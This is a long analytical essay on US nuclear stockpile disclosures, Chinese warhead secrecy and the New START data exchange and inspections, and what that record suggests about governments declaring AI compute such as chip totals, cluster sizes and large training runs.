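# American nuclear stockpile disclosure and Chinese secrecy during the silo buildup, and what they suggest about declaring AI compute

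## What a state can declare about its weapons or its computers

Nuclear transparency means giving other governments or the public information about one's own nuclear weapons. A government could reveal the size of its stockpile, the types of weapon in it, where it keeps them, how it plans to use them, what it spends, and how much uranium and plutonium it holds for making more. *Truth or Dare* (Oliker, Stärk and colleagues, 2023) points out that no nuclear-armed state has chosen to reveal everything. The United States has revealed the most. It has at times published the exact size of its stockpile, and until 2023 it exchanged detailed data with Russia under New START, the treaty that limited both countries' deployed long-range nuclear weapons from February 2011 to February 2026. China has never published a warhead number, and the public learned of its new missile silo fields in 2021, when outside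 researchers found them in satellite images.

States could make similar declarations about AI compute, meaning the specialised chips, and the data centres housing them, that developers use to train and run AI models. The United States and China have little record on declaring compute, but each has a decades-long record on warheads that could serve as evidence. That record needs careful reading because officials and newspapers use "stockpiles", "arsenals" and "deployed" weapons loosely, and the numbers behind those words differ by thousands.

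### One arsenal, several numbers

The usual source for the number of American nuclear weapons is the Nuclear Notebook, a series of estimates that staff of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, write for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives three figures, about 3,700, about 1,770 and about 5,042, which are consistent because each counts a different set of weapons.

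The 3,700 warheads in the military stockpile are those in military custody, whether active or inactive, deployed or stored. The Federation counts some 1,770 of them as deployed, meaning that they are on a missile or at an air base ready for use. Roughly 400 are on land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, with a range above 5,500 km), 970 on submarine-launched missiles, 300 at bomber bases in the United States and 100 at air bases in Europe. The other 1,930 are stored as a "hedge" against technical failure or a bad turn in world politics. About 1,342 retired warheads have left the stockpile but remain intact until the Department of Energy dismantles them, and they bring the total inventory to 5,042.

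Retired warheads can wait a long time to be dismantled. The U.S. Department of Energy reported dismantling 69 warheads in 2023, compared with 1,369 in 1994. At the 2023 pace, the present queue would take nearly twenty years to clear. Dismantlement also leaves plutonium cores behind. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that nearly 20,000 of these cores are stored at a plant in Texas. They aren't considered weapons, but a foreign planner estimating how fast the United States could rebuild its arsenal would want to know about them.

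New START produced yet another figure. The State Department declared 1,419 deployed warheads as of 1 March 2023, some 350 fewer than the Federation's 1,770. Most of the gap comes from the counting rules. Under the treaty each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons its base had in store, and the bombs in Europe did not count at all. The Federation includes both the bombs in Europe and any weapons at bomber bases that crews could load quickly. One can nearly rebuild the treaty figure from the Federation's own numbers: 1,370 warheads on missiles, plus one for each of about 50 deployed bombers, comes to 1,420. (The fit is closer than it deserves to be, since analysts have long leaned on treaty totals in making their estimates.)

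A government can pick a flattering number without lying. It can also change one number without changing another. The 400 American ICBMs carry one warhead each, and another 400 warheads for them are in storage. Loading the stored warheads would double the number of deployed ICBM warheads without changing the size of the stockpile.

### The arsenals in 2026

The estimates below are for the beginning of 2026 and come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page the Federation has since updated. An asterisk marks an estimate based at least partly on a figure the state declared. The last two rows give those declared figures.

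| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 1,770* | 1,796* | 34 |
| Stored | 1,930 | 2,604 | 586 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700* | 4,400 | 620 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 | none |
| Total inventory | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 |
| Last stockpile figure the state declared | 3,748 (September 2023) | none | none |
| Last New START count of deployed warheads | 1,419 (March 2023) | 1,549 (September 2022) | not a party |

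The American stockpile estimate is the official count of 3,748 warheads in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), minus those that the Federation of American Scientists thinks have been retired since. The release of that count also gave outside estimators a rare chance to check their work. According to the Federation's *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*, its earlier estimate was 3,708, which was 40 warheads, or about 1 per cent, too low. This was an easy test because Washington had recently declassified the figure for September 2020, and American warhead programmes produce many budget documents.

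The last treaty count for Russia supports little beyond the estimate of deployed warheads. Oliker and colleagues note that Moscow has never given a total for its non-strategic warheads, the ones for shorter-range weapons. The estimate of 4,400 relies instead on an American statement. In March 2026 US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, put the Russian arsenal at approximately 4,600 warheads. In response, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) raised their estimate of the non-strategic part in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*.

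Every figure in the Chinese column is an estimate made outside the Chinese government. SIPRI and the Federation both give 620 warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), gave the Federation's earlier figure of "approximately 600" in March of last year. The SIPRI and Federation figures are not independent, because Kristensen and Korda helped produce both. The table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, by Kristensen and colleagues (2026), does at least show how the total is reached, with 509 warheads for land-based missiles, 72 for submarines, 20 for bombers and 19 for launchers still entering service. Several of the entries are assumptions. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the analysts assume that a third of them have a nuclear role. They assign 150 warheads to the new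 silos because they think China has made about half of what the silos will eventually need.

The Pentagon's estimate, in the "low 600s", agrees with the figure of about 620, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though nobody outside China has a better number. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that they can reach a figure above 600 from the forces they observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Without those warheads, the total would be nearer 460. They also warn that governments and private analysts can end up citing each other in a circle. American forecasts about China have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the actual number in the low 200s.

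### Publishing, exchanging, inspecting and watching

A declaration is a state's own statement of what it holds, whether published or given privately to another party. The Pentagon's figure for China is therefore not a declaration, nor is a satellite photograph of a silo. The word "transparency" is often used for four different things: publishing a total, exchanging data privately, letting inspectors in, and being observed without consent.

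An adversary learns the size of a force from a published total and, after a few years of publication, whether it is growing. It does not learn where the warheads are and has no direct way to check the total. A strong state gives up little by publishing this figure and may even benefit. Oliker and colleagues argue that deterrence requires some openness, since a threat works only if the other side believes the state has the means to carry it out. They add that a weaker country gains nothing by exposing its weakness and may do better to leave others guessing.

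A data exchange is a reciprocal, scheduled declaration between treaty parties, usually in more detail than the public sees. Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other numbers, new types, new deployments and notice of exercises, and sent more than 25,000 notifications in all. The public got aggregate totals. An adversary can check each entry in a detailed declaration against its own intelligence, so there is a real risk that a false one will be discovered. Each party also receives the same detail in return, which a government does not get by only publishing a total.

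Verification means checking a declaration by inspection, satellites or technical measurement. An inspector who counts the warheads on one missile learns whether the declaration was true of that missile on that day. If inspectors choose the missile themselves, at short notice, a modest number of visits makes the whole list more credible, because the host cannot know which entry they will check. American and Russian inspectors made a total of 328 such visits before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. However, inspectors need a declaration to check, and visiting a declared base reveals nothing about an undeclared one.

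A state can observe an adversary's arsenal without permission. Satellites pick out silos, submarines, air bases and construction sites, and military parades and leaks fill in some of the rest. These sources give a fair count of large fixed objects but a poor count of warheads. China is thought to keep nearly all of its warheads in storage away from the launchers, so even a perfect map of its silos would not show how many hold missiles or how many warheads each missile would carry. Kristensen and colleagues recount a similar problem with Russia. In January 2025, the State Department reported with high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the treaty limits during 2024, but it could not determine whether Russia had stayed below the limit on deployed warheads, because it was no longer receiving data or conducting inspections.

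These acts also carry different risks. A second-strike force is the part of a state's nuclear arsenal that it expects to survive an attack and be able to use in retaliation, and much of it survives by being hard to find. Oliker and colleagues observe that a state would undermine that force by revealing the positions of its submarines or mobile launchers. A government can publish the total number of its weapons without revealing where they are.

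### What a declaration of AI compute could contain

In computing terms, an AI model is a very large set of numbers, which its developer adjusts during a training run by repeatedly passing data through the model. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The similar abbreviation FLOPS refers to a chip's speed, in floating-point operations per second. Training takes place on a cluster, a group of chips with links fast enough for them to share a single job. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and its operator uses 40 per cent of that capacity for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The run takes 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Half as many chips would do the same work in 200 days.

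A government could declare the number of AI chips in the country, the locations of its data centres, the sizes of its clusters, or a list of training runs above some FLOP threshold. Each option raises a version of the warhead problem.

Like a stockpile figure, a chip total would need rules about what counts, such as whether to include chips still in their boxes, old chips that nobody would use for a large model, or chips abroad that a domestic company owns or rents. Chips also differ greatly in speed, so a useful total would have to convert them into a standard unit, and any conversion would be about as artificial as counting a bomber as one warhead.

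Cluster sizes are more like a count of deployed weapons, because they affect what a country could do soon. A million chips on one campus are more useful than a million scattered over hundreds of small sites, at least for a single large training run. Site locations are comparable to weapon locations, which nuclear states prefer to keep secret. But a large data centre, like a silo, cannot move and is hard to hide from satellites, so an adversary may well know where it is without knowing what is inside.

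Training runs have no good counterpart in a warhead count, because a run is an event, more like a missile test than a missile. Once it ends, the developer uses the same chips for other work. A declaration of runs would depend on the developer's records and on where the threshold is set. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the run in the example would have to be declared, but one a quarter of its size would not. A reluctant developer would therefore have a reason to keep a run just below the threshold or to report one run as several.

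Warheads also differ from AI chips in who knows how many there are. A state owns its warheads and knows the number, so if it doesn't declare it, the only reason is that it is unwilling to. AI chips mostly belong to companies, and a government would have to make those companies report to it before it could declare a national total. A state that hasn't declared its compute may therefore be unwilling to, or may not know the total.

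Whether a state's openness about warheads predicts its openness about compute depends on its reasons. If China withholds its warhead count out of a general habit of military secrecy, it would probably withhold its chip totals too. If it does so because a small arsenal is safer when nobody can count it, the same reasoning applies to chips only to the extent that they are vulnerable in the same way. The motives of the United States are also uncertain. It has published the size of its stockpile in some years and refused in others, and may have been following a principle or only doing what was convenient at the time.

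## The American stockpile number, published and withheld

The United States has no standing rule on publishing the size of its stockpile. When the Pentagon first released a current total, in 2010, it did not promise updates. Each later figure needed a separate decision, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* points out. Since then, the first Trump administration and the Biden administration have each released the number at least once and refused to at least once.

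### The decisions from 1993 to 2026

In December 1993 the Department of Energy released year-end totals for 1945 to 1961. Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) names the document as *Summary of Declassified Nuclear Stockpile Information*. Its newest figure was 32 years old. The department had proposed declassifying the size of the stockpile as early as 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Pentagon blocked the proposal. (Some of the Federation's later pages date the release to 1994 or 1996 and have it run up to 1994. The official fact sheets give December 1993 and stop at 1961.)

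The U.S. Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), released on 3 May 2010, put the stockpile at 5,113 warheads as of 30 September 2009. It also gave the total for every year back to 1962, including the peak of 31,255 in 1967. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Background Briefing on Declassification of U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (2010), officials would not say how the total divided into active and inactive warheads, which types it included or how many weapons were in Europe. They said only that there were "several thousand" retired warheads.

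Updates followed, including Pentagon fact sheets on 29 April 2014 and 27 April 2015. In 2015 Secretary of State John Kerry also disclosed that there had been about 2,500 retired warheads as of the previous September. The first Trump administration continued the practice in March 2018, when it released the September 2017 stockpile total of 3,822 warheads.

A year later, in April 2019, the same administration refused to release the stockpile total for September 2018 or the number of warheads dismantled that year. Late in 2020 it also turned down a request for the 2020 figures. The Biden administration reversed this policy on 5 October 2021, when it published a total of 3,750 warheads for September 2020, along with the totals for 2018 and 2019.

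The Biden administration then stopped publishing the number too. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home*, observers expected Secretary of State Antony Blinken to announce the September 2021 total at the August 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which commits its nuclear-armed members to pursue disarmament. Blinken gave only a percentage reduction since 1967. In 2023 the government rejected requests for the 2021 and 2022 totals, and in February 2024 it rejected a request for the 2023 total. It released all three in July 2024.

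No newer total had appeared by early 2026. In that February's Nuclear Notebook, Kristensen and colleagues still used the September 2023 count and wrote that publication "largely depends upon the whims of the administration in power". The status page they updated this year lists no release after 2024. Neither source reports a refusal since January 2025, although the Federation has usually publicised the refusals it receives. The second Trump administration therefore seems to have let the series lapse without announcing it.

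The figures below come from the 2024 fact sheet of the U.S. Department of Energy. The American fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Stockpile at year's end | Dismantled during the year | When the total became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3,822 | 354 | March 2018 |
| 2018 | 3,785 | 243 | October 2021, after a refusal in April 2019 |
| 2019 | 3,805 | 284 | October 2021 |
| 2020 | 3,750 | 184 | October 2021, after a refusal in late 2020 |
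| 2021 | 3,713 | 214 | July 2024, after a refusal in 2023 |
| 2022 | 3,768 | 122 | July 2024, after a refusal in June 2023 |
| 2023 | 3,748 | 69 | July 2024, after a refusal in February 2024 |
| 2024 and 2025 | unpublished | unpublished | no release known |

The government released every total it had withheld between 2019 and early 2024, up to three years late, and none was remarkable. Over the seven years the stockpile varied by no more than 109 warheads, about 3 per cent of the total. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the small rises and falls to warheads moving in and out of the stockpile for maintenance.

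The United States made its largest stockpile cuts of this century while the total was secret. Under George W. Bush the stockpile fell from 10,526 warheads in September 2001 to 5,273 in September 2008, with a drop of 2,144 in fiscal 2007 alone. His administration announced that it was cutting the stockpile "nearly in half" but never disclosed the starting total. Publishing a total therefore does not show that a government is more willing to reduce it.

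### How a release happens

The stockpile total belongs to a legal category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. The Atomic Energy Act creates a class of nuclear secrets known as Restricted Data. Federal regulations (eCFR) allow the Department of Energy and the Pentagon to jointly move information from that class to Formerly Restricted Data if it relates "primarily to the military utilization of nuclear weapons".

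Most other government secrets are classified under a presidential order that provides for automatic declassification. Formerly Restricted Data has no such provision, the Federation of American Scientists explains, and the Departments of Energy and Defense must both agree before any of it can be released. Anyone may request a release. Usually, an outsider petitions for a particular figure, the joint Formerly Restricted Data Declassification Working Group considers the petition, and the Department of Energy replies.

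The Federation of American Scientists petitioned in October 2017 for that year's stockpile total and received it about five months later. Its *2017 Nuclear Stockpile Total Declassified* quotes Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the Energy Department's head of classification: "Your request was the original driver for the declassification." Without the petition, the figure might well have stayed secret because nobody acted to release it.

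Weston-Dawkes also signed the next year's refusal. Aftergood (2019) reports in *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile* that the Energy Department had not objected to releasing the 2018 total, but the Pentagon had, and one objection is enough to block release. Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation's project on government secrecy and wrote most of its petitions, had heard of similar cases before. In 2010 an Energy classification official told him, "We get blamed for a lot of stuff that's not our fault."

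The working group's decisions can also seem inconsistent. The National Security Archive's *7,00 Warheads in NATO's Forces* (2015) describes two related requests for Cold War figures. The group declassified the number of nuclear weapons aboard Navy surface ships from 1953 to 1991, but refused to declassify another set of weapon numbers that also ran into the thousands.

The petition process doesn't explain the most important releases, however. The 2010 disclosure came out of the Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration's study of nuclear policy, after a commission led by two former defense secretaries had recommended it. In 2021 Aftergood asked for the number in March and had still received no official answer when the government published it in October. In 2024 the Federation wrote to President Biden after its petition had failed, and the release followed four months later, though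 it is unknown whether the letter made the difference. Political leaders can get the number released if they want to, but when they have no strong view the rules favour secrecy, because two departments must agree to a release and the number stays secret if nobody acts.

### Reasons given and reasons withheld

At the U.S. Department of Defense briefing on the 2010 release, a senior official said that the government should classify information only where necessary, and that publishing the stockpile total would help efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He also tied the release to the treaty that Washington hoped to negotiate after New START. That treaty was to cover stored and shorter-range warheads as well as deployed long-range ones, so negotiators would have had to discuss the size of the whole stockpile. He hoped that American openness would be "a model" for others, and named China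 as a country from which the United States wanted more openness.

Reporters had heard that the intelligence agencies resisted publishing the figures. The official denied it, but described several rounds of questions to those agencies to make sure that the figures would not help anyone build a bomb. The questions continued after the posture review was finished. The review caused no visible trouble later. The 2024 fact sheet repeats much of the 2010 reasoning and adds American commitments under the NPT.

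The refusals gave almost no reasoning. The 2019 letter stated that the information "cannot be declassified at this time". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size*, the second refusal used nearly the same words. The working group did not address Aftergood's arguments, made in his petition, that a credible official count strengthens deterrence and builds confidence, and that it was useful even if other countries did not follow at once.

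The closest thing to an explanation came from an official whom Aftergood did not name. The official said that publishing had been meant partly to set an example, but Russia had not become more open in return. The official added that "it's not a bilateral world anymore" and that the Pentagon wanted more openness from China too. This may be an honest account of the Pentagon's thinking, but it doesn't explain the timing, because Russia and China had been just as silent in March 2018, when the same administration released the previous year's total.

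Shortly after the 2019 refusal, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists listed other possible motives: a general turn towards secrecy as rivalry with Russia and China grew, hostility to anything Barack Obama had started, and a secret increase in the stockpile, which he doubted. He was right about the disputed number, at least. The total that the Pentagon withheld was 3,785, or 37 fewer than the year before. The Federation suggests that the silence of 2022 and 2023 was a reaction to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That is plausible, but the government didn't give it as a reason, and the war was still going on when it released the numbers in 2024.

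Meanwhile, American diplomats kept praising transparency. In May 2023, between two refusals, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and welcomed the data that the United States, France and Britain had published on the size of their arsenals. On 6 June, Bruce Turner, the American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, addressed a special session on nuclear transparency. The newest total he could offer was for 2020, and the two departments turned down the request for the 2022 figure that same day.

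The record suggests that officials prefer openness but give it up easily, either when the Pentagon objects or when relations with Moscow are bad. The government published the total too often for its release to have been dangerous, but officials did not have to defend the gaps, as they would have if publication were a settled commitment.

### What the releases told outsiders

The Federation was estimating the stockpile before the government published it, and four official totals can be set against its estimates.

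| Official total for | Official figure | Federation's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | 5,113 | 5,200 | 1.7 per cent too high |
| September 2013 | 4,804 | 4,650 | 3.2 per cent too low |
| September 2020 | 3,750 | 3,800 | 1.3 per cent too high |
| September 2023 | 3,748 | 3,708 | 1.1 per cent too low |

The most impressive result is the one for 2009, because no current total had ever been public. It is even better than it looks. Kristensen, in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, notes that the estimate dated from February 2009, seven months before the date of the official count. The stockpile shrank by 160 warheads during that fiscal year. If it did so at an even pace, the true total in February was about 5,210, and the estimate was wrong by only ten or so. (The Federation has since described its error in 2010 as 13 warheads, presumably measured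 against a newer estimate.)

The last two comparisons are less informative because the estimators had official totals to start from. Using the 2020 figure as the estimate for 2023 would have missed the official total by two warheads, which is closer than the Federation's estimate.

Estimates of the retired warheads have been much less accurate. In early 2021 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that 1,750 were waiting to be dismantled, but the official number was about 2,000. The Federation's *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* traces the error to an assumption that the government was still dismantling around 300 warheads a year, when the pace had slowed to 184 in fiscal 2020. By 2024 the gap had widened, as the Federation's estimate was 1,336 and the official number was again about 2,000.

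This error may have returned. About 2,000 retired warheads were awaiting dismantlement in September 2023, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate 1,342 for early 2026. To reach that number, the Department of Energy would have had to dismantle some 270 a year, even if no more warheads had been retired in the meantime. It dismantled 69 in fiscal 2023. Unless it has sped up dramatically since, the estimate of 5,042 for the total American inventory is several hundred warheads too low.

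Outsiders learned little new about the size of the stockpile from official disclosure, but a good deal about dismantlement. This is probably because the budget documents and treaty data analysts rely on reveal much less about the pace of dismantlement than about the stockpile's size.

Readers also can't always tell from a published total why the stockpile changed. The 2021 release showed that it had grown by 20 warheads between September 2018 and September 2019. The Federation of American Scientists first suspected that the increase came from the W76-2, a new low-yield warhead for submarine missiles that entered production in February 2019. It then added that the government might instead have returned some retired warheads to the stockpile. Even specialists with good sources could not tell which explanation was right. An adversary who had just the total would have learned only that the stockpile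 had grown slightly.

One advantage of an official figure over an equally accurate private estimate is that officials can talk about it. Aftergood argues that while the total is classified, officials cannot discuss it in public or be questioned effectively about it. At the 2010 briefing, for example, a reporter suggested that the whole inventory, including retired warheads, was between 8,000 and something over 9,000. An Energy Department official replied that he would dispute this but could not give the right number because it was still secret.

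### Whether other countries followed

Kristensen expected the 2010 release to put "significant pressure" on the other nuclear powers. Britain had already announced in 2007 that it would keep fewer than 160 operationally available warheads, and France had announced in 2008 that it would have fewer than 300 in total. China had said only, in 2004, that its arsenal was the smallest among the nuclear-weapon states, and Russia had given no stockpile figure.

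The Federation of American Scientists found that by 2019 Britain and France had followed the United States in publishing more about their arsenals. Both were American allies that had already been fairly open. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had disclosed neither the size nor the history of their arsenals.

Even that gain has not lasted. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads and announced that it would stop publishing figures for its operational stockpile, deployed warheads and deployed missiles. Kristensen and Korda record that it has confirmed this policy twice since, and they see nuclear-armed states generally becoming less transparent. In early 2026 France announced that it would also stop disclosing its numbers.

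The Federation of American Scientists contends that Trump's secrecy gave Britain political cover to stop publishing its own figures. The dates fit, since Britain stopped while the American figures were still secret. But a government about to raise its stockpile ceiling has its own reason to stop publishing, so Britain might have done so whatever Washington did. Similarly, Britain and France may have become more open after 2010 partly because of the American example, or they may have done so anyway.

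Critics of disclosure conclude that it has given the United States no leverage and makes it look naive. The Federation answers that it never expected Russia or China to respond quickly. It says publication lets American diplomats challenge other countries' secrecy without looking like hypocrites, helps to rebut rumours of a hidden build-up, and gives voters facts about their own government. These are decent reasons to publish, and most of them hold even if no other country follows, but they are not evidence that any will.

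Russia and China have not published a stockpile figure in sixteen years, which is strong evidence against the idea that one country's example is enough. The evidence is imperfect, because the United States twice stopped publishing its own figures and never released more than a few totals. But Russia and China did not respond even when the United States was publishing regular updates and its example was clearest.

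Withholding the number has worked no better. The Pentagon may have hoped in 2019 that its silence would persuade Russia or China to trade their figures for American ones, but neither did so before the Biden administration released the number unilaterally in 2021, or during the second gap in publication that followed. Russia did give the United States detailed data on its deployed forces for most of this period, but only in exchange for American data under New START.

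## The New START data exchange

The stockpile total is a single figure for each year. Under New START, the United States and Russia sent each other long lists of their individual missiles, bombers, silos and bases, corrected the lists within days when something changed, and let each other's inspectors check them. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers. Each government used the data to judge whether the other was keeping to those limits.

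### The database and the notifications

New START required each government to send the other a full set of data within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force on 5 February 2011, and a fresh set every six months after that. The first six-month period began on 1 March 2011, so the published counts are for 1 March and 1 September. The State Department explained these procedures to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

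The database listed forces base by base. An entry for a silo base gave the number of missiles inside and outside silos, the number of warheads on the missiles in silos, and the number of silos with and without a missile. It gave the location of the silos to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, or within about a kilometre. An entry for an air base listed both the bombers based there and those present on the day. The database also gave the dimensions of each type of missile, so inspectors could confirm a missile's type by measuring it.

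The treaty allowed weapons that rely on concealment to stay hidden. The database listed a submarine under its home port, and neither side had to give notice of a patrol. Road-mobile missile launchers could leave their bases without restriction, because the negotiators thought weapons that could survive an attack made war less likely.

Every missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier made up of letters and digits. Warheads had none, so the two governments could follow a particular missile for years but not a particular warhead.

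Between the six-monthly updates, each side notified the other of changes through a dedicated communications centre in each country. US State Department slides count 43 types of notification. Some of the deadlines were:

| Event | Deadline for telling the other side |
|---|---|
| A new solid-fuelled missile leaves its factory | 48 hours before |
| A missile enters or leaves a launcher | 5 days after |
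| Work starts on scrapping or converting a weapon | 30 days before, and again within 5 days of the start |
| A major exercise with heavy bombers (one a year) | 14 days before |
| The number of warheads on missiles changes | the next six-monthly update |

Under New START, the United States would learn a new Russian missile's identifier two days before the missile left the factory, in time to point a satellite at the gates. Later notifications would report its arrival at a base, its placement in a silo and any removal for maintenance. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected the United States to gradually get a sense of each missile's routine, according to a passage quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. An inspector who found a missile with an unlisted identifier would have strong evidence of cheating.

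### How one missile tested the list

Satellites cannot count the warheads on a missile, so the two countries relied on inspections. Each could make ten inspections a year at the other's operating bases and eight at places such as storage and repair sites.

Visits to operating bases came at short notice. A team of up to ten inspectors landed at an agreed airport and, within four hours, named the base it wanted to see. The host then had one hour to freeze the base, after which it could not take missiles away, open silo doors or start work on the warheads. The host had 24 hours to get the inspectors there. If more than half of the base's land-based missiles were elsewhere, the team could pick another base or go home without using up one of its visits.

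At a missile base, the inspectors received a written list of the number of warheads on every deployed missile before they chose one to check. At a silo, they could use a satellite receiver to confirm that it was the right one, and they watched the door open. The host could take the front section of the missile to a separate building and cover the warheads to hide their shape. The inspectors checked the building for hidden warheads, and each then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered objects from no more than five metres away. This let them count the missile's warheads without learning how they were designed. If the host claimed that an object on the missile was not nuclear, it had to prove this, and could use a radiation detector to do so.

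Because the list came first, every false entry on it risked discovery. Suppose a country has 500 deployed missiles and has secretly put an extra warhead on 50 of them. Inspectors who pick a missile at random have a 10 per cent chance of finding one of the 50. Over ten visits the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, and over thirty visits, three years' worth, it is about 96 per cent. A country that cheated on only five missiles would probably get away with it for years, but five extra warheads would hardly matter. (Some visits would go to bomber bases, which lowers these odds. Inspectors could also choose missiles that their intelligence agencies already suspected, which raises them.)

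### From 1,419 warheads to 1,770

For treaty purposes, a "warhead" was a unit of account. On missiles, the two sides counted each reentry vehicle, the part that carries a weapon down through the atmosphere, as one warhead, even if the weapon inside was conventional. Counting the reentry vehicles actually on each missile was stricter than the method in the 1991 START treaty, which assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the earlier method gave an upper limit on deployed warheads but not necessarily the true number.

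Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so the same rule would have given a count of zero, even though the weapons were stored at or near the base. The negotiators instead agreed to count each bomber as one warhead. The State Department defended this low figure by arguing that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike.

The last American figures were for 1 March 2023, when the United States had 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers. That is an average of about two warheads each, though the average isn't typical of any of them. The table below splits these official totals using unofficial estimates for early 2026 by Kristensen and colleagues.

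| | Deployed missiles or bombers | Warheads under treaty rules | Warheads in the independent count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | about 212 | about 970 | 970 |
| Heavy bombers | about 50 | about 50 | 300 |
| Bombs in Europe | outside the treaty | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 662 | 1,419 (the rows add up to 1,420) | 1,770 |

The bomber rule accounts for about 250 of the warheads missing from the treaty total, and the bombs in Europe account for the other 100. The treaty total is closer to the number of warheads that could be launched within minutes, though it is still slightly too high because the bombers would need loading. The independent count is more useful for a war that starts after a few days of preparation.

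The treaty count could also change even if the arsenal stayed the same size. According to The Moscow Times (2023), the American figure had been 1,515 a year earlier, so it had fallen by 96. A missile that leaves its launcher for maintenance stops counting as deployed, and so do its warheads. The stockpile changed by only 20 warheads between September 2022 and September 2023, so the United States had probably stored most of the 96 rather than retired them.

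### What Russia received and what the public received

The public saw three totals for each country: deployed missiles and bombers, deployed warheads, and all launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. After the first release, Kristensen complained in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* of "just six numbers". The two governments had published far more under the earlier START treaty.

| | What Russia received | What the treaty let Washington publish |
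|---|---|---|
| Missiles, bombers and launchers | numbers by type and base | totals, and more detail if it chose |
| Warheads | numbers by base, and for each missile during an inspection | totals, and more detail if it chose |
| Silo coordinates, base diagrams and identifiers | all of them | nothing, unless Russia agreed |
| Data from missile test flights | up to five launches a year, in equal exchange | its own, if it chose |

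Each government could publish the other's three totals, but needed consent to release anything else it had learned about the other's forces. Inspectors had to keep what they saw confidential even after leaving the job. The treaty therefore required only some of the secrecy, since each country remained free to describe most of its own arsenal.

New START gave the two governments a more accurate warhead count than START had, but the public got less information. The United States was also giving Russia, its main nuclear rival, data that it could not give its own citizens.

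### Weapons outside the exchange

New START did not cover stored warheads or shorter-range weapons. The 1,419 warheads the United States declared for March 2023 equalled 38 per cent of the 3,748 in its stockpile that September.

The gap mattered because a country can put stored warheads on missiles that have room for them. *FACTBOX* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS, calls these warheads "breakout potential" and notes that the treaty did not count them. The notification rules did not require a country that began loading them to report the change until the next six-monthly update, although an inspection might reveal it sooner.

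American officials knew about these omissions when they signed. The State Department told the Senate that the next negotiations with Russia should cover stored and non-strategic warheads. Those negotiations never produced a treaty, so neither country has ever had to give the other an inventory of all its warheads.

### How the exchange ended

Inspections stopped first, in March 2020, when the two governments agreed to pause them because of Covid-19. They had carried out 328 by then, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, and they never carried out another. Together they were allowed 36 a year, or 324 over the treaty's first nine years, so they had used nearly all of their allowance.

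In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists put the total number of notifications at 19,852, and TASS gives 25,311 by 1 February 2023. (Other totals from shortly before the suspension range from 25,017 to 25,449.) In March 2022, days after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia and the United States still sent each other their scheduled updates, an exchange the Federation called "amazing" in *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance*.

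The attempt to restart inspections failed in the summer of 2022. The US State Department (2023) says it had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June, but that Russia refused an American inspection in August. Russia replied that Western sanctions had made inspections one-sided, because its inspectors could not get flights, transit visas or means of payment. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach of the treaty for refusing inspections.

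In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation in New START, and the suspension took effect on 28 February. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits on its forces, but it stopped sending the required data and notifications. When the State Department published the March 2023 totals, the Russian column read "not provided". The United States released its own totals voluntarily that May, saying that transparency reduced the risk of misperception and costly arms races, as quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 27 No. 20*.

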